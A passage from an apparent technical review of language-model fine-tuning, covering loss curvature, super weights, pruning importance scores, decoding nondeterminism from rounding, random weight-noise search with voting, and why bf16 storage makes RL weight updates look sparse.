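In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) extended the method to OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model and studied the smaller Pythia models more closely. They estimated curvature by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights. For Pythia-160M, they found a few isolated steep directions when the distance between the settings was 0.0001 to 0.001. At distances of 0.00001 and 0.01, these directions disappeared and the results resembled those for a random matrix, so the choice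 of distance can hide the pattern.

Language models tolerate so much random noise partly because their average sensitivity is close to that of the flat directions. If one direction has a sensitivity of 10,000 and a million others have 0.01, the average is about 0.02. A random step of length 0.01 then causes a typical divergence of about 0.000001, compared with 0.5 for a step of the same length along the steep direction. Gradient searches, like those of Chen and colleagues, can find the steep directions that random noise mostly misses.

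### Approximations and stand-ins for curvature

Many methods save computation by measuring curvature one layer at a time, which assumes that changes in different layers do not interact. Granziol and Juarev tested this on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights. They multiplied the full Hessian by a random vector, then repeated the calculation with each layer's part of the vector alone. If layers did not interact, the two results for each layer would match, but their relative error averaged 0.94 and their cosine similarity 0.31. In a coding model with 1.3 billion weights, the cosine similarity was close to zero. As in the second two-weight example, the effect of a change in one layer can depend heavily on changes in the others.

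Layer-by-layer results are limited because they leave out interactions between layers. For example, *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) found that curvature in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics fell off roughly as a power law, but it measured only changes to the singular values of each matrix and set all interactions between layers to zero.

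Zhu and colleagues judged that measuring steep directions directly would take too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning, so they used "principal weights" as a stand-in. These are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the weight matrix. RLVR changed these weights less often than chance would predict, and the researchers infer that it avoids steep directions. This inference depends on principal weights being a good stand-in for steep directions, and rounding also hides small changes to large weights.

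Smaller singular values can also be important. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) describes an experiment on the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, which determine what information attention passes between tokens. Setting 7,013 of their smaller singular values to zero reduced the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 66% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing.

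### Flat on average, steep for one prompt

Both $F$ and the Hessian are averages over many texts. Suppose a direction has a sensitivity of 10,000 for one prompt in a million and zero for all the others. Its average sensitivity is 0.01, the same as the flat direction in the two-weight example. A step of 0.01 along it produces an average divergence of only 0.0000005, but a divergence of 0.5 for that one prompt.

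*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) found a pattern of this kind in language models. Many examples relied on the steep components of the weight matrices, while components that were flat on average could be steep for a few examples. Removing the flat components suppressed the recitation of memorised text. Logical reasoning, fact recall and arithmetic also depended on the flat components, to different degrees. The paper cautions that a flat component might hold precise, sophisticated structure and not just memorised text.

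### Single weights that ruin a model

In the most extreme cases, a single weight matters more than thousands of others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and it produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 5.67 to 1,211 on encyclopaedia text. A perplexity of 6 is equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens. Setting the 7,000 largest other weights to zero reduced accuracy only to 69.2%.

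Yu and colleagues named such weights super weights and found at most six in any model they examined. All were in the down projection, the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, and most were in early layers. A super weight and the input it multiplies are both unusually large, so their product dominates the weighted sum and makes the output extremely large. Each later layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so this large value persists through the model.

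Restoring the enormous value after removing the super weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. Removing it made common words and punctuation more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

These experiments changed a weight by 100%, far more than fine-tuning usually does. A weight can be essential without being sensitive to small changes, because the loss may be nearly flat around its trained value and rise steeply further away. Yu and colleagues found that increasing super weights by some factor slightly improved accuracy.

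### Do all models have super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag re-examined the finding in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). For five models, they used the weight positions that the earlier work had found by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs. For five others, they chose the largest weights. The table shows eight of the ten models, with their accuracy on four-choice school science questions.

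| Model | Weights set to zero | Selected by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Spikes | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Spikes | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Spikes | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Spikes | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Spikes | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Size | 9.5 → 9.5 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
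| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Size | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | Size | 24.1 → 24.0 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The other two models, both from the Llama family, were also unaffected. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect does not extend to all language models. Their results show that size does not identify super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, yet removing the Qwen weights had no effect. But the researchers did not search the unaffected models for spikes, so those models could still contain super weights.

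Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect some fragility of this kind in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*. They searched 21 models for essential neurons, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's output. Setting four neurons to zero raised the perplexity of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B from 13 to about 379,000. In a 70-billion-weight model, removing two neurons left the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France at 46%, but removing a third reduced it to 0.0005%. These results do not prove that a single weight is critical, because silencing a neuron removes the effect of thousands of weights at once.

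*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, provides better evidence that some models lack super weights. Wesel tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A search for spikes found candidate super weights in every model, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when they were removed. Its three super weights were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as critical. Three other models kept working, although Wesel notes that their spikes might originate outside the down projection, and the method covers only the down projection.

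### Why training the important weights fails

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether training only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to improve a model, using OLMo-1B and the science questions.

| What was trained | Trainable weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| Super weights and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.59% |
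| Random positions in the same layers | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| Low-rank adapter on the same layers | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the super weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, while training random positions slightly improved it in the one run that tested this. OLMo-7B's accuracy also fell, from 73.3% to about 26%, when only its super weights could change. The term "super weights" is used loosely here. Yu and colleagues found only two in OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 or more weights trained in each run must have been counted as super weights only because of their size.

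A likely explanation is that Adam moves weights by similar amounts even when their gradients differ greatly, so the weights that multiply very large inputs change the output most. In the super-weight runs, the trained weights moved by 8% on average and by up to 31%, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. The training loss fell, but perplexity on new text rose sharply. Subramanian and colleagues propose a feedback loop between large weights, activations and gradients, but do not prove it.

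### Combining size, gradient and input

Removing a weight $w$ means changing it by $-w$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss for that weight and $H$ is the loss's curvature along it, the loss changes by approximately

$$-w g + \tfrac12 H w^2.$$

A weight may have little effect if $g$ and $H$ are tiny, even when the weight is large, or if it is already close to zero, even when its gradient is large. The gradient $g$ is proportional to the weight's input activation $x$, and the curvature $H$ is proportional to $x^2$. So if two weights feed the same output number and one has an input 10 times larger, that weight has 10 times the gradient and 100 times the curvature.

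Subramanian and colleagues tested the curvature prediction in Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing candidate super weights with random weights from the same matrix. Inputs 5 to 10 times the typical size should have given curvature ratios of 25 to 100. The mean ratio was 2.48 and the median 0.86, although the largest was 74.5. The prediction applies to weights that feed the same output number, but the random weights could feed any output number. Differences in the backward signal may therefore have obscured the effect.

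They also changed each weight by 0.0001 and compared the effects on the loss. The median candidate had only 1.09 times the effect of a random weight, but the largest ratio was 72. The candidates included several weights from every layer, so most were probably not true super weights.

Researchers have built importance scores from different parts of the formula. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. This score measures the weight's contribution to the layer's output and ignores the backward signal. Removing the lowest-scoring weights preserved performance much better than removing the smallest weights.

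Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score weights by the first-order term $-wg$, which they call WAG. It measures how sensitive the loss is to relative changes in a weight, since raising a weight by 1% changes the loss by about $0.01\,wg$. Zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, or half a millionth of the weights in LLaMA3.2-3B, reduced the model's accuracy to nearly zero on most of the four tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or gradient alone did far less damage.

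However, removing the weights with the most negative WAG also ruined the models, even though to first order it should have lowered the loss. The first-order term can therefore find sensitive weights without correctly predicting the effect of removing them completely. Most of the weights it selected were in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones.

An older score, optimal brain surgeon (OBS), uses curvature to estimate how much the loss would rise if a weight $w$ became zero and all the others adjusted to compensate. The estimate is $w^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{ii})$, where $H$ is the full Hessian and $i$ is the weight's position. Datta and colleagues compared several scores by keeping the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups in 16-bit precision and rounding the rest to 4 bits. The table gives the average share of coding problems solved.

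| Score used to choose the groups | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Size of the weight | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| OBS | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Size of WAG | 35.2% | 53.3% |
| OBS and WAG combined | 36.1% | 53.6% |

Choosing by size did little better than choosing at random in either model. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the scores that used gradients or curvature did clearly better, but the gap between OBS and WAG was smaller than the variation between runs. In Gemma3-12B, all five results were within 1.3 percentage points of one another.

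## How a small shift in scores becomes different text

A weight change affects the model's output by shifting the logits, whether it follows a steep direction or consists of many small changes that add up. Users of a language model usually don't see the logits, only the tokens the model picks one after another.

### A threshold at every token

If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

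$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the token probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the token with the highest logit. The choice stays the same until another token's logit becomes the highest, and then it switches to that token.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, have a realistic chance, and a weight change raises B's logit by 0.1.

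| Case | A's logit | B's logit | A's probability | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 5.00 | 4.95 → 5.05 | 51.2% → 48.8% | A → B |
| Clear preference | 5.00 | 2.00 → 2.10 | 95.3% → 94.8% | A → A |

Only the near-tie now gives a different word.

Many chat services instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. This method has no threshold, and in the near-tie the same shift makes B 2.5 percentage points more likely. A setting called temperature controls the randomness by dividing the logits before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

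### One different token changes the rest

The program appends each chosen token to the input and runs the model again. Once the old and new models choose different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so their later logits can differ by far more than 0.1.

Suppose each new token has a 1% chance of differing while the two texts are still identical. The chance that the texts still match after $n$ tokens is $0.99^n$, which is 13% after 200 tokens. By then 87% of answers have diverged, and half have diverged by token 69. With a chance of only 0.1% per token, 18% diverge within 200 tokens and 63% within 1,000. In real text the rate varies, because some tokens are nearly certain and others are open choices, but long answers have many chances for a near-tie.

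### How much text changes when the weights do not

Rounding can also shift logits, so texts can diverge even when both runs use the same weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, a 16-bit format common for language models. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If they are instead added to 1 in turn, the total rounds back down to 1 each time.

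The order of additions depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of requests the computer processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial services give varying answers even at temperature zero. A passage quoted by the blogger Willison attributes this mainly to batch size varying with the load on the server. Suiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that the company's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

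Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 set-ups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in the batch size. For a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation was 1.0 point, although over 90% of the answers diverged at some token. With 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% diverged.

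In one of their examples, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. The gap between the two logits changed by about 0.125. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are also 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit in that range could account for the change.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bf16 with fp16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of answers differed, depending on the model and the task. They tested TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 59 answers diverged. In 30 of these, the top two tokens were exactly tied in bf16 at the point of divergence. The typical gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001 where answers diverged, compared with 5.9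 in answers that stayed the same. The rounding error accumulated inside the network was similar in both groups, so whether the text changed depended mainly on this gap. Of the 59 diverging pairs of answers, 24 differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

These measurements give a baseline for judging weight changes. Rounding moved each logit by about 0.026 in TinyLlama, so a different answer to one prompt is weak evidence that training had a particular effect. For accuracy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times that of one run, or about 13 points for the DeepSeek model on the contest. DPO and RLVR together raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score on the 2024 contest by 38 points, well above that. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise. When Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at random, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek model's score across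 set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.4 with 64.

### Random weight changes that improve a model

In Gan and Isola's noise experiments, described earlier, the share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original on GSM8K rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to 64% for the 32-billion-weight one. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%.

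Gan and Isola describe the weight settings around a large pretrained model as a thicket of task experts, and argue that these experts are specialists. They ranked 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, coding, story ordering and chemistry. The rankings for different tasks agreed less in larger models, and copies that did well on one task often did badly on another. However, the rankings would also disagree if the copies differed only by luck, so this disagreement alone cannot prove specialisation.

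They then turned random search into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model, each with random noise of standard deviation 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. For each new question, let all 50 answer and return the most common answer.

RandOpt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Countdown from 10.8% to 63.6%, and Olmo 3 7B Instruct's from 64.8% to 85.0%. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. But RandOpt took a vote over 50 answers per question, while the reinforcement-learning models gave only one. When Gan and Isola also used voting with the competing methods, those methods reached about 79% on Countdown with the Olmo model.

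A single selected copy performs much worse than the vote. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026), Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 copies per run. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on Qwen2.5 models.

| Task and model size | Original | Best single copy | Vote of 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5% | 66.1% | 72.4% |
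| MATH-500, 1.5B | 41.0% | 39.8% | 53.6% |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2% | 14.6% | 36.0% |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5% | 18.9% | 50.1% |

Gan and Isola's larger search found better single copies. The best copy of the 1.5B model gained 9 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH-500. Voting added another 8.5 points on GSM8K and 11 on MATH-500.

Choosing the copy with the best score also makes that copy look better than it is. If a model answers two thirds of questions correctly, its score on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.3 points. If the errors in the scores of 1,000 equally good copies were independent, the best score would be about 11 points too high. Real copies share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect, but Dufour and colleagues found that the best copy of Olmo 3 7B Instruct beat the original by 11 points on the questions used to select it and by only 2.4 on new ones.

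### Most of the gain without touching the weights

Dufour and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested how much of the network needed noise to produce them. Adding noise to just one of the model's blocks recovered much of the gain on Countdown. In the first block, adding noise to any single component, such as one attention matrix, recovered at least 85% of that gain.

They then kept the model's weights fixed and made each "copy" by adding a different list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, to the logits at every step. Each list stayed the same for all questions, so each copy had lasting preferences for some tokens over others. For Olmo, the random numbers in the main experiments had a standard deviation of 2, much larger than the shift of 0.1 in the worked example. A bias of +2 multiplies by about seven a token's probability relative to a token with no bias.

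The table gives results from their closest replication of the original procedure, with 5,000 copies and a vote of 50. The last column gives results from a vote over 50 random samples from the unaltered model at temperature 0.7, without any selection.

| Task and model | Original | Noise in weights | Bias on logits | Ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Olmo 3 7B | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
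| GSM8K, Olmo 3 7B | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500, Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| Coding, Olmo 3 7B | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| Chemistry, Olmo 3 7B | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |

The difference between weight noise and logit bias was statistically detectable in only six of the 28 combinations of model and task. The logit bias did better in three of those six and worse in the other three.

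A bias on the logits is close to a weight change, since some networks have trainable biases in that position. Because it cannot alter any computation inside the network, the gains do not require new internal abilities. Two results suggest that weight noise works in the same way, though it could still produce similar scores by a different mechanism. As reported earlier, the first-order logit shifts reproduced most of the token changes that weight noise of this size caused. Also, in nine of 12 tests, combining weight noise with a logit bias did no better than the more effective of the two alone.

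The last column separates the effect of voting from that of selection. For the Olmo model, voting over ordinary samples matched RandOpt on several tasks. Selection appears to matter more for the weaker Qwen model on Countdown, but part of the gap between voting and RandOpt there comes from the choice of temperature. In a related test, sampling at the best temperature reached 34.3%, compared with 37.4% for RandOpt.

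Dufour and colleagues also checked whether the selected weights were special. On new Countdown questions, pairs of selected Olmo copies averaged 69.7%, pairs of random copies averaged 69.4%, and the original model scored 67.7%. The selected changes were no more related in direction than random changes are. Averaging the weights of the selected copies into one model gave 68.4% on the full test, far below the roughly 91% that the same kind of copies reached by voting.

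### How wide a target random noise has to hit

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, suggest why random search finds good single copies for some behaviours and not for others. They start from the view that pretraining already supplies most of the abilities that fine-tuning brings out. For each of nine behaviours, such as answering in French or copying the input, they trained one vector per layer that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal values. They then rotated and rescaled these vectors to see how much they could change them before the behaviour faded. Typically, at least half the effect survived at lengths from 0.61 to 1.86 times the original, or at rotations of up to 50°.

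The lengths and angles that preserve half the effect form a region whose size differs between behaviours. If random weight noise works by landing in such a region, it should succeed more often when the region is wide. Gröger and colleagues tested this with 18 models. They made 300 noisy copies at each noise level, kept the 20 that scored best on 32 examples, and tested those individually, without voting, on 64 new ones. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and gained at least 10 points on the new examples.

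When the 162 pairs of model and behaviour were divided into quarters by the size of the region, the search had found an expert for 0% of the pairs in the narrowest quarter, 3% and 10% in the next two, and 17% in the widest. The trend fits the explanation, but it is based on only 12 successes, and a third factor could make a behaviour both robust and easy to find.

The same search on GSM8K found experts in 12 of the 18 models. The experts shifted the models' internal values in somewhat the same direction as a vector trained on the task, with a median cosine similarity of 0.23. They also tended to solve the same new problems. Gröger and colleagues conclude that random search and training arrive at the same state. A cosine of 0.23 is weak support for that conclusion, but the overlap is evidence that the improvement in some single copies is not purely statistical. Cendra and colleagues used a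 guided search instead of pure random sampling and found an altered 3B model that scored 34.5% on new Countdown questions, compared with 15.5% for the original, though later runs did not find it again.

The region account and the logit-bias experiments are compatible. A fixed logit bias is also a constant push, applied after the last layer, and some behaviours may need only a rough one. Still, useful single copies account for less than half of RandOpt's gains in most of these tests. Voting contributes the most, and selection helps mainly when the original model is weak. In the strong Olmo model, weight noise mostly serves to vary the answers, and ordinary sampling does that well too. Dufour and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion weights, so these shares could differ in the larger models where Gan and Isola found good copies to be most common.

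### Changed wording and changed ability

A model can write different text without becoming better or worse at a task. When Du and colleagues compared number formats on a coding benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same program in only 26.2% of cases, but the two programs had the same test result, pass or fail, in 97.6%.

On GSM8K, by contrast, changing the number format switched 19% of the same model's final answers between right and wrong. The model sometimes gets these questions right and sometimes wrong, and the first different token can decide which. Rounding does not change its ability to do arithmetic. Du and colleagues note that two runs can disagree on many such questions and still have similar overall accuracy. The share of correct answers over repeated samples is therefore a better measure of ability than a single greedy answer.

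Even a reliable rise in accuracy can come from how answers are formatted. Gan and Isola examined the GSM8K answers that became correct when they applied RandOpt to Qwen2.5-3B. In 19.0% of all questions, the original model had already found the right number but had written it in a format that the strict checker rejected. In another 12.3%, the original answer was wrong and the vote corrected it. So about three fifths of the newly correct answers came from fixing the format. Length limits can also change measured accuracy. Dufour and colleagues recorded 51.0% for the original Olmo model on MATH-500 when they cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, and 63.3% when they allowed 2,048.

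On the chemistry task, selection can reward a habit of giving the same answer every time. The model has to assign each reaction to one of ten types, and always naming the most common type scores 31.9%. RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 6.3% to exactly 31.9%, and so did the random logit bias.

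## Small updates and rounding in language-model fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's stored weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after this stage, counting direct preference optimization (DPO) as a form of reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

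Nearly every matrix had changed weights, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse matrix can have such a high rank. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with one nonzero entry in each row and column has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are nonzero. A high-rank update can also have most of its magnitude in a few directions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well on average, at 41.9% against 40.3% in one case and 72.2% against 69.8% in the other. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the full run, but many weights would also be that close to their values before training. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight must move in the same direction for a hundred steps to change by that much.

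The proposed explanation for the sparsity is that reinforcement learning mostly uses text the model already finds probable, which calls for little change. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left less than 8% unchanged. Adding a penalty on KL divergence made almost no difference to the sparsity. The models came from different projects, so differences in learning rate may account for part of the contrast.

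Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found that models trained with a teacher's feedback on their own answers learned to combine known facts in new ways, but learned few new facts. Accuracy was 79% on unfamiliar problem structures and only 13% on facts the models had not known. Tang and Yang did not measure the weights. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the training objective restored much of the factual learning, so training on a model's own answers is not the only cause.

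Zhu and colleagues object that the earlier study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. They instead count a weight as unchanged only if the two stored bf16 numbers are identical. The gap between the two kinds of training remains under this test, as this selection from their results shows.

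| Starting model | Training | Stored weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | SFT | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | RLVR, long run on mixed tasks | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | RLVR on mathematics | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | RLVR on mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | RLVR on mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | RLVR on mathematics | 91.7% |

The unchanged share also depends on when one looks. In the runs that *Sparsity Curse* tracked, it fell gradually as reinforcement learning went on.

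### How bf16 hides a small step

A bf16 number has eight significant binary digits, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values is therefore wider for larger weights, and near 0.02 it is about 0.00012. A stored weight changes only when the exact value passes the midpoint between the stored value and its neighbour, about 0.00006 away. If the exact value starts at the stored value and grows by 0.000001 at each training step, the stored weight changes after about 61 steps.

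| Size of weight | Gap between bf16 values | Steps of 0.000001 before the stored value moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 488 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | about 8 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000095 | 1 |

The small steps can accumulate only if the program stores them. Most training programs keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a 32-bit format whose values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. The optimiser updates this master copy, and after each step the program rounds it to produce the bf16 copy used to run the model. For 60 steps the bf16 weight stays the same while the master weight moves towards the midpoint between two neighbouring bf16 values, and then the bf16 weight jumps by 0.00012.

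Some programs omit the master copy to save memory. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) tested the consequences in robot-control models trained by supervised learning on recorded demonstrations. Without a full master copy, at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights disappeared at every step Singh checked. The table gives the share of simulated tasks the robots completed.

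| Model | Learning rate | Most weights in bf16 only | All weights in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

Each update lost to rounding was less than 0.4% of its weight, but at the lower learning rates these updates together accounted for most of the difference between a robot that worked and one that did not. The runs at those rates were too short for either version to finish learning, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be after full training. The gap for SmolVLA at its default learning rate also shrank to 4.2 points when the robot replanned its movements more often.

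### Sparse updates or sparse copies?

Standard RLVR programs keep a master copy of the weights, so researchers can compare it with the rounded copy. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SparseRL-Sync* for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, counting how many weights changed in a single training step.

| Number format | Weights that changed per step |
|---|---|
| fp32 (master copy) | 99.46% |
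| fp16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 | 0.07% |

The underlying update is the same in every row. Fp16 shows more changes than bf16 because it has three more significant binary digits. Fp8, an 8-bit format, shows fewer changes than bf16. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% of bf16 weights stayed the same per step in models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. The sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone were enough to predict that 95 to 98% of the weights would not change. These results are hard to reconcile with Mukherjee and colleagues' description of 72% of the weights in one run as never updated.

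Experiments that changed the training conditions also point to rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues found that storing the weights in fp32 also removed most of it, without improving the model's performance. The sparsity also occurs without reinforcement learning. Singh examined 40 published SmolVLA models that other people had fine-tuned on demonstrations, with most weights stored in bf16. In the typical model, 22% of the weights in the sampled matrices were identical to the originals.

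Zhu and colleagues reply that rounding cannot be the whole explanation, because the master copy accumulates small steps. Over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight could move 0.003, about 50 times the distance from a weight of 0.02 to the midpoint where it would round to a new value. Yet more than a third of the weights were unchanged even after the long runs in their collection. They infer that training consistently favours some weights over others.

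That may be right, but cancellation would have much the same effect. If the signs of the 3,000 steps were random, the steps would typically add up to about 0.000055, just short of the 0.000061 needed to change a stored weight of 0.02. A stored weight can therefore be the same after a long run even though the optimiser moved it at every step.

On this evidence, the sparsity is real in the bf16 files that developers release, but it poorly describes what training did. SFT updates look dense largely because SFT takes bigger steps. In the OLMo figures given at the start, its learning rate for a 7B model was about 60 times that of RLVR.

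### A three-part explanation

Zhu and colleagues combine three mechanisms in their Three-Gate Theory. Each training step can change the model's probabilities only a little, the structure of the pretrained model steers the update towards certain weights, and rounding hides the smallest weight changes. The evidence for rounding is the strongest, for the reasons above.

Each step of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes the model by a limited amount, partly because the model trains on its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards text it would never have written. Many RLVR methods also clip the objective, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one round. If clipping keeps the ratios within that range, the KL divergence per step is small, and a limit on the weight change follows from the Fisher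 information. In one run without an explicit penalty, the divergence grew slowly and steadily. However, the limit applies to a single step, and a run has hundreds or thousands of steps.

Steering is the most original part of the theory and the hardest to establish. Zhu and colleagues compared each weight matrix's singular values, and the directions it stretches most, before and after training. Both changed little under RLVR but substantially under SFT. They take this as a sign that RLVR avoids the directions that matter most to the pretrained model.

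But any small update leaves the singular values nearly unchanged, whatever its direction, because no singular value can change by more than the update's spectral norm. The updates from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning probably differed greatly in size. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that SFT updates were 10 to 100 times as large as those from reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues matched the models on mathematics scores in one comparison, but this does not remove the difference in update size.

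They also examined where the changes landed in five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and methods. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of positions in one block that changed in both runs by the number that changed in either. The ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for random positions. Rounding alone would produce some of this overlap, because in every run a smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight. The changes formed stripes along particular rows or columns. *Sparsity Curse* compared the updates of two RL-trained models as vectors and found them nearly perpendicular in every layer, so runs can evidently change similar sets of weights in unrelated directions.

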